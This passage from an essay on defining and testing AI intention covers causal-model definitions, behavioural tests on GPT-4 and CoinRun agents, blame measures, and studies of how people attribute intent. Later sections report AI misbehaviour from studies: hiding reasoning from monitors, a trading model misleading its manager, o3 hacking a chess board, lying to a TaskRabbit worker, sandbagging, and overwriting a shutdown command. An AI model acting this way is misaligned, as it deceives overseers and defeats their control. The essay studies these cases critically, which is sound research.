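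Their basic approach also assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure, which would exclude the nephew who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. Compagno and Zennaro suggest relaxing this assumption for more complex systems by taking the agent's beliefs into account, citing *Intents in Actions* (Halpern and Friedenberg, 2025).

Compagno and Zennaro also criticise approaches that put the agent inside the causal model, and they count the approach by Ward and colleagues among these. They argue that a variable for the agent's intention creates a loop, because the effects of an action then help to determine the action. This criticism does not apply to the revision, whose models contain no loops and no variable for intention. The revision identifies intention by comparing policies, and its model needs no causal link from the user's watching back to the recommender's choice.

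### Which policies to compare

Like the 2018 definition, the revision depends on the choice of reference set. Ward and colleagues conclude that the recommender showing addictive content intentionally causes the user to watch. This holds only if the reference set excludes the helpful policy of matching the user's taste, which is just as good for the recommender.

The choice also affects which users the recommender intentionally influences. Suppose the only alternative is to show comedy to everyone, which yields 1.0. If drama lovers were going to watch anyway, this policy would yield 1.4. Comedy lovers would have watched under this policy too, so the recommender intentionally causes only drama lovers to watch.

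These answers are compatible if each one explains why the recommender chose addictive content over a particular alternative. For a user worried about manipulation, the most important alternative is the helpful policy. In the original example, the recommender has no reason to prefer either. If addictive content also kept people watching for longer, and the recommender valued the extra time, it would choose addictive content over the helpful policy with the intention of increasing watch time.

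### One decision and many replies

The models in the revision contain only one decision, and Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work. That one decision can be the choice of a policy covering many moves, so the definition can apply to a companion app that adapts its replies over an hour. Ward and colleagues argue that choosing a policy also captures commitment, since it commits an agent to its future decisions. Bratman would want more, because Ana's intention to visit her mother involves resisting the temptation to reconsider, and the definition does not explain why an agent would stick to its policy. Training produces a chatbot's policy, and the chatbot then computes each reply separately, so it does not even choose its policy in the ordinary sense.

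Assessing a policy as a whole also makes it harder to say what a particular reply was for. One solution is to compare the policy with another that differs only in that reply, such as one that replaces a plea with a plain goodbye. If the app would do no worse with the goodbye, it did not intend anything by that plea, even if the policy as a whole was meant to keep the user talking.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead includes commitment in its definition of intention for agents that make a series of decisions with partly random results. It calls agreement on a formal definition an open problem and notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multiagent systems called the attempt "the road to hell".

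### When several reasons would be enough

Ward and colleagues use minimal sets to handle people who act for several reasons. In their example, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which is a side effect. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so donating yields 7. Keeping the money would yield 4 if Alice were sure to get one benefit anyway and 8 if she were sure to get two, so she would keep it only in the second case. Each pair of benefits is therefore a minimal set, and the definition correctly implies that Alice intends all three.

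The result is less convincing when one benefit is much larger than the others. If helping people is worth 8, the other two benefits are worth 1 each and the donation costs 3, donating still yields 7, but now she would not donate if the people were certain to be helped anyway. The definition therefore implies that she does not intend to get the tax deduction. One could defend this on the ground that she would have donated without the deduction, but that defence fails for the student who studies for both good grades and a job. The job alone would have been reason enough to study, but under both the revision and the 2018 definition, she does not intend to get the job.

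Minimal sets of settings create a similar problem. In the companion app example, the user's staying is worth 10 and pleading yields 5 on average. Suppose the plea's 60% chance of working consists of a 52% chance that the user is lonely and an 8% chance that the user is bored. If lonely users were going to stay anyway, a plain goodbye would yield 5.2 on average, more than pleading does. The lonely setting is therefore enough on its own, and the minimal set leaves out the bored one. As a result, the app doesn't count as intentionally causing bored users to stay, even though it gains as much from a bored user who stays as from a lonely one.

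Suppose the app also distinguishes users who are lonely in the evening (45%) from those who are lonely in the morning (7%). Guaranteeing that the evening users stay is no longer enough, because a plain goodbye would then yield only 4.5. Adding the bored users raises this to 5.3, so the evening and bored settings together form a minimal set. By the definition, the app now intentionally causes bored users to stay, only because it divides lonely users into two groups.

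A simpler rule would avoid this problem. Once a variable qualifies as intended, the rule would count every setting in which fixing that variable's value would make the alternative policy better. Bored users would then count regardless of how the app classified lonely users, and the sleeping user would still not count. The rule would not help with Suzy's bottle, because Suzy gains nothing from making the shattering certain when Billy is ready to throw.

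## Inferring an AI's intent from its behaviour

Subjective intent depends on an agent's own beliefs and utilities, which are hard to extract from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that requires only observing a system's behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If a companion app pleads in order to keep its user, it should stop pleading when the user is certain to stay.

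### Behavioural intent

Let Γ(*M*) be the policy that a system adopts in environment *M*, and call this policy π. Now let an intervention guarantee that each variable in a set *Y* has, in its own settings, the value it would have under π. Write *M*[*Y*, *W*] for the resulting environment, where *W* is the collection of those sets of settings. The system behaviourally intends to cause the outcome of a variable *O* in setting *e* if *O* belongs to *Y*, *e* is among the settings for *O*, and

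Γ(*M*[*Y*, *W*]) ≠ Γ(*M*).

As before, the variables and the settings must be minimal. But *M* now represents the actual environment instead of the agent's picture of it, and the formula contains no utilities.

Taken alone, this condition is very easy to meet. A thermostat switches the boiler off if something else guarantees a warm room, so it behaviourally intends the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and hold that it suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. Their Theorem 14 states when behavioural and subjective intent coincide:

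1. The system is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention.
2. It follows π instead of an alternative only if π has a strictly higher expected utility.

To see why, suppose that guaranteeing an outcome makes the system switch from π to π′. The guarantee gives the outcome the value it already had under π, so π is worth as much as before. Since the system is optimal, π′ must now be worth at least as much as π, which is the inequality that defines subjective intent. Conversely, suppose that inequality holds. If π′ is now strictly better than π, an optimal system must switch to it. If the two are equal, an optimal system could stay with π, but the second condition rules this out.

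Such a tie occurs in the example of the user who might fall asleep, where addictive content and the disliked genre both yield 1.4 once awake users are certain to watch. An optimal recommender could therefore keep showing addictive content, and an observer would miss its intention. The companion app is easier to test because it loses 1 for each plea, which gives it a reason to stop.

### Whether real models meet the conditions

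Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 approximately met the conditions, because it adapted to changes in its prompt and did well at tasks ranging from programming to translation. But a system can do well at many tasks without maximising one utility function under every intervention. The condition can also become trivial, because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. The theorem is informative only if a fairly simple utility function fits the system across many situations.

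Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal they have been given. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. From this they calculated how tall a tower the model could build if it made full use of that ability. Its goal-directedness was

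(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

If a model's towers averaged 17 cm, where random choices would average 15 cm and full use of its abilities would average 18 cm, its score would be 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each task and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The best performers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were close to fully goal-directed. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. If the list of subtasks leaves out something the larger task requires, a model can also score low because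 it lacks an ability rather than because it isn't trying.

The agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) coped well with goals that required an intermediate step, but goal-like cues that were irrelevant to its task affected its behaviour. This matters for the test of intent because an added sentence could change what a model does even if the sentence has no bearing on the model's aim.

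The theorem also requires the system's picture of its environment to be roughly correct. Ward and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's result that any system that stays close to optimal under many changes must have learned an approximate causal model. More recently, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred beliefs from models' outputs and found that highly capable models are usefully described as having them. In general, the more capable the model, the better an inferred belief predicted its outputs. The assumption about beliefs is therefore probably safer for today's models than it was for GPT-4, though a system can have accurate beliefs without stable aims.

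### The CoinRun agents

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies. In the default version, the coin is always at the right end. Langosco et al. (2022) and Shah et al. (2022) studied reinforcement-learning agents trained on this version. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the right end.

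Ward and colleagues used these results to illustrate behavioural intent. The default agent kept heading for the end of the level even when the coin was in front of it, so they concluded that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places went for the coin, and no longer travelled to the end when the coin was in front of it, so they concluded that this agent did intend to get the coin.

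They add that a full test would check every minimal set of outcomes, which is infeasible. The experiment shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the default agent to go to the end. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level might have behaved the same way. Moving the coin was the more informative part of the experiment because it separated two outcomes that had always occurred together in training.

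### The GPT-4 demonstrations

Ward and colleagues (2024) also tried the test on GPT-4, intervening by adding a sentence. In one case, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended chewing an aspirin unless they were allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

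The result also fits other readings. A model that had merely learned what doctors say in each situation would change its advice too. So would a model that was only playing Frankish's chat game, because a cooperative speaker does not tell people to do what they have already done.

In the next case, GPT-4 had a hidden instruction to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 suggested a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess what it was. If the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that this was a good choice. If the question mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 still hinted, this time at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. So mentioning just any fruit was not enough to stop the hints.

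In a variant, GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first hinted at monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". It thus treated "monkey" as a means of getting the user to say "banana".

The last case is the hardest to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a naive application of the definition implies that it had intended to teach the user how to make explosives.

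Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the added sentence changed what GPT-4 believed. It may not have recognised the recipe until the user named the explosive, much as Chisholm's nephew did not recognise his uncle in the road. In that case it did not intend to teach anyone to make C-4. The second is that GPT-4 recognised the recipe from the start, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional. Even so, the user's new knowledge could have been a foreseen side effect of translating the text.

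The problem arises because the intervention was a message. A sentence in a prompt can change more than its intended target, unlike an intervention on a single variable in a causal model. It can also change what the AI believes about the user, which topics it associates with the request and which of its aims are most active. The sentence may also fail to have its intended effect, since the AI may not believe it.

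Further prompts could narrow down the explanation. If GPT-4 also refused when the user wrote "I know nothing about C-4", the refusal would be a response to the word "C-4" and not to the guarantee. If it still translated the text when the user claimed to know "this procedure" by heart, that would also suggest it had responded to the word. To test whether the model's belief or its goal had changed, one could ask it in a fresh conversation what the French text describes. A correct answer would make it less likely that GPT-4 had failed to recognise the recipe.

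The published demonstrations are single exchanges, and Ward and colleagues themselves judged whether the replies differed in meaning. GPT-4's replies could vary between runs and with small changes to the prompt's wording, so these examples illustrate the method but don't establish how often the model behaved this way. A statistical study would need many versions of each prompt, repeated runs and neutral sentences for comparison.

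### Blocking an outcome

One can also test whether an outcome is intended by making it impossible and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) gives the example of sport, which makes people fit and wins some of them medals. To find out whether athletes train for the medals, one could bar a random half of them from competitions. If the barred athletes trained as much as the rest, medals were not their reason for training.

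Blocking and guaranteeing give the same answer when the values of the outcomes are additive. Suppose an action brings benefits *a* and *b* and a loss *c*, and doing nothing yields 0. If *a* is guaranteed, the agent has no reason to act when *a* ≥ *a* + *b* − *c*. If *a* is blocked, it has no reason to act when 0 ≥ *b* − *c*. Both conditions reduce to *c* ≥ *b*, so the other benefit does not exceed the loss.

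Using both methods would make a test of the companion app more convincing. Researchers could take several hundred farewells and randomly add one of three sentences to each. The first says that the user's plans have fallen through and they will be chatting all evening, the second that the user is boarding a plane and about to lose their connection, and the third mentions the weather. An app that pleads in order to prolong the conversation should plead less in the first two cases than in the third. A single trigger word would be unlikely to explain that result, and an app that only imitated a needy lover might well keep pleading with someone boarding a plane.

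Compagno and Zennaro propose the same kind of experiment for finding out why people smoke. They also try to detect whether an agent is present at all. They simulated a house where nobody touches the heater, and across 10,000 observations the heater and the weather varied independently, as expected. When they added an agent that switched the heater on whenever the room would otherwise be cold, the two became correlated, which the original causal model could not explain.

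This method requires a causal diagram and data, plus experiments on the effects if the aim is to find out what the agent wants. It would give wrong results if the diagram were wrong. The same correlation would appear without anyone acting if the builder had connected the boiler to an outdoor sensor, and a thermostat would produce it too. The data would also show no trace of an agent that did exactly what would have happened without it.

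### Scoring how hard an agent pursued an outcome

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures intention on a scale. It uses Markov decision processes, models in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. For any outcome, one can compute the highest and lowest probabilities that any allowed policy could give it, *P*max and *P*min, and the probability under the agent's own policy, *P*. The thesis defines

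agency = *P*max − *P*min, and

intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

A quotient near 1 means the agent did almost everything it could to bring about the outcome. Agency measures how much the agent could affect the outcome, and so how much weight to give the quotient.

The thesis applies this to a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian. A puddle has made the road slippery, and a parked truck blocks the view. For the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 but agency was only 0.18, because no driver could have done much. The analysis therefore added variations of the accident, for instance with a drier road or no truck. A quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intent, and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that agency was at least 0.5. The table gives the results for three hand-designed drivers.

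| Driver's design | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The method classified the first driver as acting with intent and the cautious driver as acting without it. It was still inconclusive about the reckless driver after 100 scenarios, which seems right for someone who neither seeks nor avoids a collision.

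The method needs as input an accurate model of the environment and the agent's complete policy, which are rarely available for a language model. It can also give the wrong result when the agent has false beliefs. One example in the thesis is a car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80. The car would show evidence of intentional speeding in slow zones, although it is trying to keep to the limit.

Side effects are a more serious problem. If Bob sets the fire, the probability that Alice's car burns is 1, and he could have made it 0. His intention quotient for destroying her car is therefore 1, the same as for collecting the insurance money. A variation in which her car is parked away from the garage would separate the two outcomes, but the thesis's automatic methods for generating variations keep only those in which the same events still lead to the harm.

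### Scoring intentional behaviour in general

Two other proposals measure how intentional an agent's behaviour is overall, without identifying what the agent intends.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, need only a record of events in the environment and of the agent's actions. From this they compute five quantities, based on ideas from neuroscience:

- conflict, which is high if the agent's next action is hard to predict from current events;
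- control, which is high if the agent acts in ways that events had made less likely;
- memory, which is high if past actions help to predict the next one;
- endogeny, which is high if no single event predicts the next action;
- complexity, which is high if events predict the action only in combination.

Control measures resistance to distraction. Suppose a commuter usually has an 80% chance of walking straight on, but only a 40% chance when there is a $20 bill on the pavement. Walking past the bill then scores log₂(0.4/0.8) = −1 bit, and control is the total of such negative scores.

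Pandžić and colleagues expect model-free agents to score higher on memory, endogeny and complexity than simple reflexes, and agents that plan with a model of their environment to score higher still. They have not yet tested this. The measure could probably give a false positive for a slot machine whose display depended on its previous display and on a combination of two buttons, because the machine might score well on several of the five quantities without aiming at anything. A driver who always brakes at red lights would score badly on endogeny, despite braking on purpose.

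*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test for deciding how much oversight a system needs. Evaluators watch the system plan, use tools and deal with interruptions, then score its purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being told to), commitment over time and coherence from 0 to 4 each. The average score places the system on one of five levels, the highest of which starts at 3.6. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which is in the second-highest level.

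Chiappetta and Mahari say that the scale is not yet validated, and warn that a system might display intentional structure during an evaluation but not in use. The average score can also mislead. A system with no foresight and full marks on everything else would score 3.2, which puts it at the same level as the contract assistant, although the two would need different safeguards. The scale also does not measure whether a system intended a particular outcome, so even a perfect score would not show that a companion app pleaded in order to keep its user.

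### Written reasoning as testimony

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can be evidence of their intentions but, like a person's account of their own motives, it may be incomplete or wrong. In the "monkey" variant, GPT-4 wrote that it first needed to make the user say that word. The prompt included the goal and an instruction to write out its reasoning, so GPT-4 might have written something similar regardless of what produced its hints. The change in its hints after the user said "monkey" is stronger evidence of intent.

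Researchers have tested such testimony by giving models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, sometimes hidden in the question's metadata. The hint often changed the answer, so the researchers knew it was one of the causes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases, but later gives the same figure for cases in which the reasoning didn't mention it. On either version, the reasoning left out an influence on the answer at least a fifth of the time. These omissions don't establish an attempt to deceive, though some researchers have interpreted them that way. People also fail to mention things that influenced them, often because they didn't notice them.

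Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its intent. *Lessons from a Chimp* cites research suggesting that models learned to hide their intentions when developers monitored their reasoning for signs of cheating. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a bad motive, that is therefore weak evidence that it had none.

A model's stated motive is better evidence of its intent when it matches what the model then does. In one experiment, a model playing a stock trader used an insider tip, wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit this, and sometimes gave its manager a misleading report. The reasoning and the report together support the claim that the model intended to mislead its manager in that scenario, but not that it would do so elsewhere.

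Written reasoning can also guide an action without accurately describing what led to it, because the model's later words depend on what it has already written. Researchers can test whether the reasoning guides the action by editing the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes such a method for agents in a grid world, altering either an agent's written reasoning or its internal activity to see whether its action changes. If replacing a stated aim with another leads the agent to pursue the new one, the text helps guide its behaviour. If the agent carries on as before, the text may be only a commentary, and researchers would need evidence from inside the network.

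### Mental language and missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape studies relied heavily on anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted every sign made by another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign request for an orange.

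The critique finds similar faults in AI research. A researcher suggested using the website TaskRabbit and did the browsing in the test behind a well-known story, in which GPT-4 decides to hire a worker on the site and lies to him so that he will solve a CAPTCHA. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which the critique accepts as evidence of hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might just have played badly. Another paper used forms of the word "pretend" 137 times about a model, although it is unclear what pretending means for a system with no identity of its own.

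Ward and colleagues had already replied to similar worries about mental language in 2024. They argued that avoiding the word "intention" does not make a claim clearer, and quoted researchers who wrote that a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", which has no clear meaning either. If a definition can be tested by experiment, researchers can use the ordinary word and others can show that they are wrong. This answers the complaint about language well, but the complaint about method less well, because the GPT-4 demonstrations are themselves anecdotes and only the banana case has much of a control.

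*Lessons from a Chimp* also objects that many of the models were only following instructions. In a study of "sandbagging", for example, researchers told models to give wrong answers and the models did. This is a strong objection to claims about what models tend to do unprompted, but it doesn't show that the models lacked intentions. GPT-4 hinted at bananas because its prompt told it to, but by the behavioural definition it still intended the user to say the word.

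A definition of intent can also suggest the missing controls. In one experiment, researchers asked models to solve a series of maths problems and then, midway through, to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. *Lessons from a Chimp* suggests that contradictory instructions might explain this, just as a model might waver between two desserts if it were told to recommend one and informed that the other was better. Researchers could repeat the experiment but assure the models that a second system would finish the problems. A model that had resisted shutdown to get the problems solved should then comply. If it resisted just as often, getting them solved was probably not its reason, and researchers could test the contradictory-instructions explanation by checking whether it wavered just as much over desserts.

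## Foreseen side effects, blame and how people judge them

Suppose the maker of a companion app knows that the app's pleas anger some users, but keeps the pleas because they also make users stay. The anger is a side effect, even if the maker is certain it will occur, unless the maker is relying on it to make users stay. The law sometimes treats a virtually certain result much like an intended one, and calls this oblique intent. Moral discussions of side effects usually start from the doctrine of double effect.

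As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it, the doctrine permits an action if its good effects outweigh its bad ones, and if the agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means. A maker who angered users to provoke replies would therefore act wrongly, however much good resulted. A maker who only foresaw the anger would still have to show that something good outweighed it, which would be difficult if the main benefit of longer sessions was the maker's own revenue.

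The doctrine's verdict can depend heavily on how finely one divides up an outcome. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the 2018 definition implies that the agent intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend his death. The doctrine then forbids pulling the lever only if being hit by a trolley is bad in itself. It surely is, but the agent could still offer the defence that it meant to hit him, not to kill him.

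### Degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame without mentioning intention. Let *a* be what the agent did, *a*′ an alternative and φ a bad outcome. They first ask how much more likely *a* made the outcome:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a*′)).

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* for φ, relative to *a*′, is

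δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*,

where *c* is the cost of an action, for instance in effort or danger, and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger *N* is, the less the cost matters. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative gives.

In one of their examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. An agent who does nothing has no blame for the five deaths, since pulling the lever would not have prevented them. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the degree of blameworthiness is also 0.8 if the two options have the same cost. If the cost of pulling the lever is 2 higher than that of doing nothing, and *N* is 10, the degree falls to 0.8 × 8/10 = 0.64. Someone who could have saved a stranger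 only by giving up his own life may have a degree close to 0, although δ is 1.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that both *N* and the list of costs are matters of judgement, and this leeway could benefit a company. If a plea raises the chance that a user gets angry from 5% to 30%, then δ is 0.25. But if lost revenue counts as a cost of saying a plain goodbye, the company's blame shrinks as its profit from pleading grows. It would be better to count only burdens that would excuse a person.

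Blame also doesn't have to depend on what the agent believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who is too lazy to read a drug's warning and gives the drug to a heart patient, who dies from it. The drug was harmless according to the doctor's own probabilities, so they would instead judge his blame by the probabilities he should have had after reading the warning. Similarly, a developer who never checked how pleas affect users could be to blame for the anger without having foreseen it. Intention, however, depends on what the agent actually believed, because a belief someone should have had but didn't can't make them intend an outcome.

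### Blame without intention, and intention without blame

If both options are equally burdensome for the agent, an agent who diverts the trolley from five people to one has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the one death, despite not intending it. Leaving the lever alone would have given the agent a degree of 1 for the five deaths instead. A high degree of blameworthiness for one outcome therefore does not show that the agent chose wrongly overall. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one component of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

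An agent can also intend an outcome and have a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for it, as in a case devised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith. If Jones does not poison Smith's drink, Black will hand him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink for his own reasons, so Black never has to act. Jones intended Smith's death and caused it. But if Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whether or not Jones used the poison, so δ is 0 and so is Jones's degree of blameworthiness. If Black had only a 90% chance of success, the degree would be 0.1.

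Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and compare Jones to a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. The comparison helps less than they suggest, because most people would blame a poisoner whether or not a second murderer was waiting. Their framework allows a better answer if we use Jones's own probabilities. In many versions of the story he doesn't know about Black, so by those probabilities he raised Smith's chance of dying from almost nothing to 1, and he is fully to blame. We would then be judging Jones by what he believed and the lazy doctor by what he should have believed. That seems fair to both, but someone has to choose which standard to use in each case.

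A similar problem arises when many agents do the same thing. If fish stocks will collapse however little one fisherman catches, each fisherman has a degree of blameworthiness near 0, but the whole fleet, treated as a single agent, has a degree near 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this disconcerting. They suggest dividing the fleet's blame using an earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern, which depends on how many others would have had to act differently before one agent's choice mattered. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Without a rule like this, the maker of a companion app could escape blame for a user's lost sleep by showing that a rival's app would have kept the user up just as late.

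### What people infer from a choice

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied how people connect intention with permissibility. They gave 100 online participants trolley stories in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it "in order to" kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order to spare those on the main track. They also judged whether Hank valued all lives equally or only those of his loved ones.

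In all 11 combinations, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill people, although throwing the switch always did both. They were most inclined to infer an intention to kill when throwing the switch killed at least as many people as it saved, or when it sent the trolley towards the brother. That is sensible, because a harm that brings no net benefit is hard to explain as a side effect.

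The researchers modelled this with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. Their simulated observer starts with a low probability that Hank wants anyone dead, then infers which desires and values would have led him to throw the switch. The model calculates permissibility by giving a weight of 0.8 to whether Hank intended harm and 0.2 to the net number of lives saved. Its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.97, where 1 is perfect, or at 0.95 when the researchers cut its free parameters from five to three. The fit is close, but the stories all used one layout of track, and the researchers did not test the fitted model on new kinds of dilemma.

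### The Knobe effect

People answer differently when asked whether someone did something "intentionally". Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. The chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment, replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment, and goes ahead. In this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the programme helps the environment and the chairman cares just as little, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

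A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant whose order moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire. In the harmful version, 77% of participants called the effect intentional, compared with 30% in the helpful version. Across both experiments, participants gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame in the harmful versions and 1.4 out of 6 for praise in the helpful ones. Knobe suggested that this gap between blame and praise might explain why more people called the harm intentional: people call a side effect intentional partly because they blame the agent for it.

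The effect seems robust in some populations. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. About 90% called the harm intentional and fewer than 8% called the help intentional, a wider gap than in nearly all earlier studies. But a Persian-language study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, gave eight harmful and eight helpful scenarios to 416 Iranian students and did not find the asymmetry in any of them. With 26 students per scenario, the study could easily have missed the effect by chance in one or two scenarios, but it is unlikely to have missed it in all of them. The scenarios, the students or the language may explain the difference.

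Knobe's result doesn't refute definitions that distinguish intended outcomes from side effects, because it concerns what people call "intentional", not what they say an agent intends. Bratman held that one can do something intentionally without intending it, and the chairman may be an example. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether someone acted "in order to" bring about a death, most participants distinguished side effects from intended outcomes. The praise and blame ratings in Knobe's study also fit Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's scheme, in which an agent can be blameworthy for an unintended outcome but gets no praise for one.

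The philosophers Adams and Steadman accepted the finding about how people use the word "intentionally", as Knobe notes in a reply to them, but doubted that it revealed people's concept of intentional action. Saying that the chairman harmed the environment "unintentionally" would sound like an excuse, so people may avoid the word even if they think it is accurate. A survey of a companion app's users should therefore ask whether the app pleaded in order to keep them, not whether it kept them intentionally.

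### When the agent is a machine

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and people in the area either fell ill or were saved by heavy rain. Each participant read one of the 12 versions and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

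Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human or a robot, and their agreement that Jarvis "knew" he would pollute the water or "wanted" to did not differ significantly overall between the two. Whether the story gave Jarvis the knowledge mattered most. Average agreement that Jarvis wanted the pollution was below the midpoint in every version, so people tended to treat it as a side effect for both the robot and the human.

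Blame was the exception, as participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee or the company in most versions. When the robot knew of the risk, they also blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people want to find a human to hold responsible, and so play down the robot's part. This is plausible, but the difference between the two outcomes was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047).

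Other experiments have looked for the Knobe effect itself. Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, found it for a human and for an android (a robot built to look very much like a person), but not for a less lifelike humanoid robot. The usual explanations of the effect did not account for the android result. An earlier study, *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), found no overall difference in how intentional people rated the behaviour of a human and a humanoid robot. However, participants rated good behaviour as more intentional in the human, and in three of four cases rated bad behaviour as more intentional in the robot.

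The wording of the stories may explain some of these differences. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven experiments. When the stories described the agent's mental states, people rated a human's action as more intentional if its consequences were bad. They made no such distinction for a robot, though they did hold the robot more responsible for bad consequences. When the researchers removed the mental descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people instead ascribed more intention for good consequences than for bad ones, to humans and robots alike. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people default to charitable explanations when a story does not mention a guilty mind. Since wording can reverse the result, a percentage from any one story is a poor measure of what people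 think about robots in general.

These experiments compare a machine with a human in the same role. In practice, a person usually gives an AI system a task, and the two share the blame. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gives an AI a harmless goal, and the AI chooses a harmful way to achieve it that loses money. The 50 participants considered the AI more of a cause than the user, and more blameworthy. They rated the AI's ability to foresee the loss at 67.9 on average, and the user's at 38.1. They also thought the loss would have been much less likely without the AI (16.1) than without the user (38.3). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure makes a similar comparison of probabilities, but it gives the agent a different action instead of removing the agent. A fifth of the participants' written explanations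 mentioned the AI's autonomy. Because the experiment used only one story, it can't show how much the result depends on the AI choosing the means itself.

### Belief or a way of speaking

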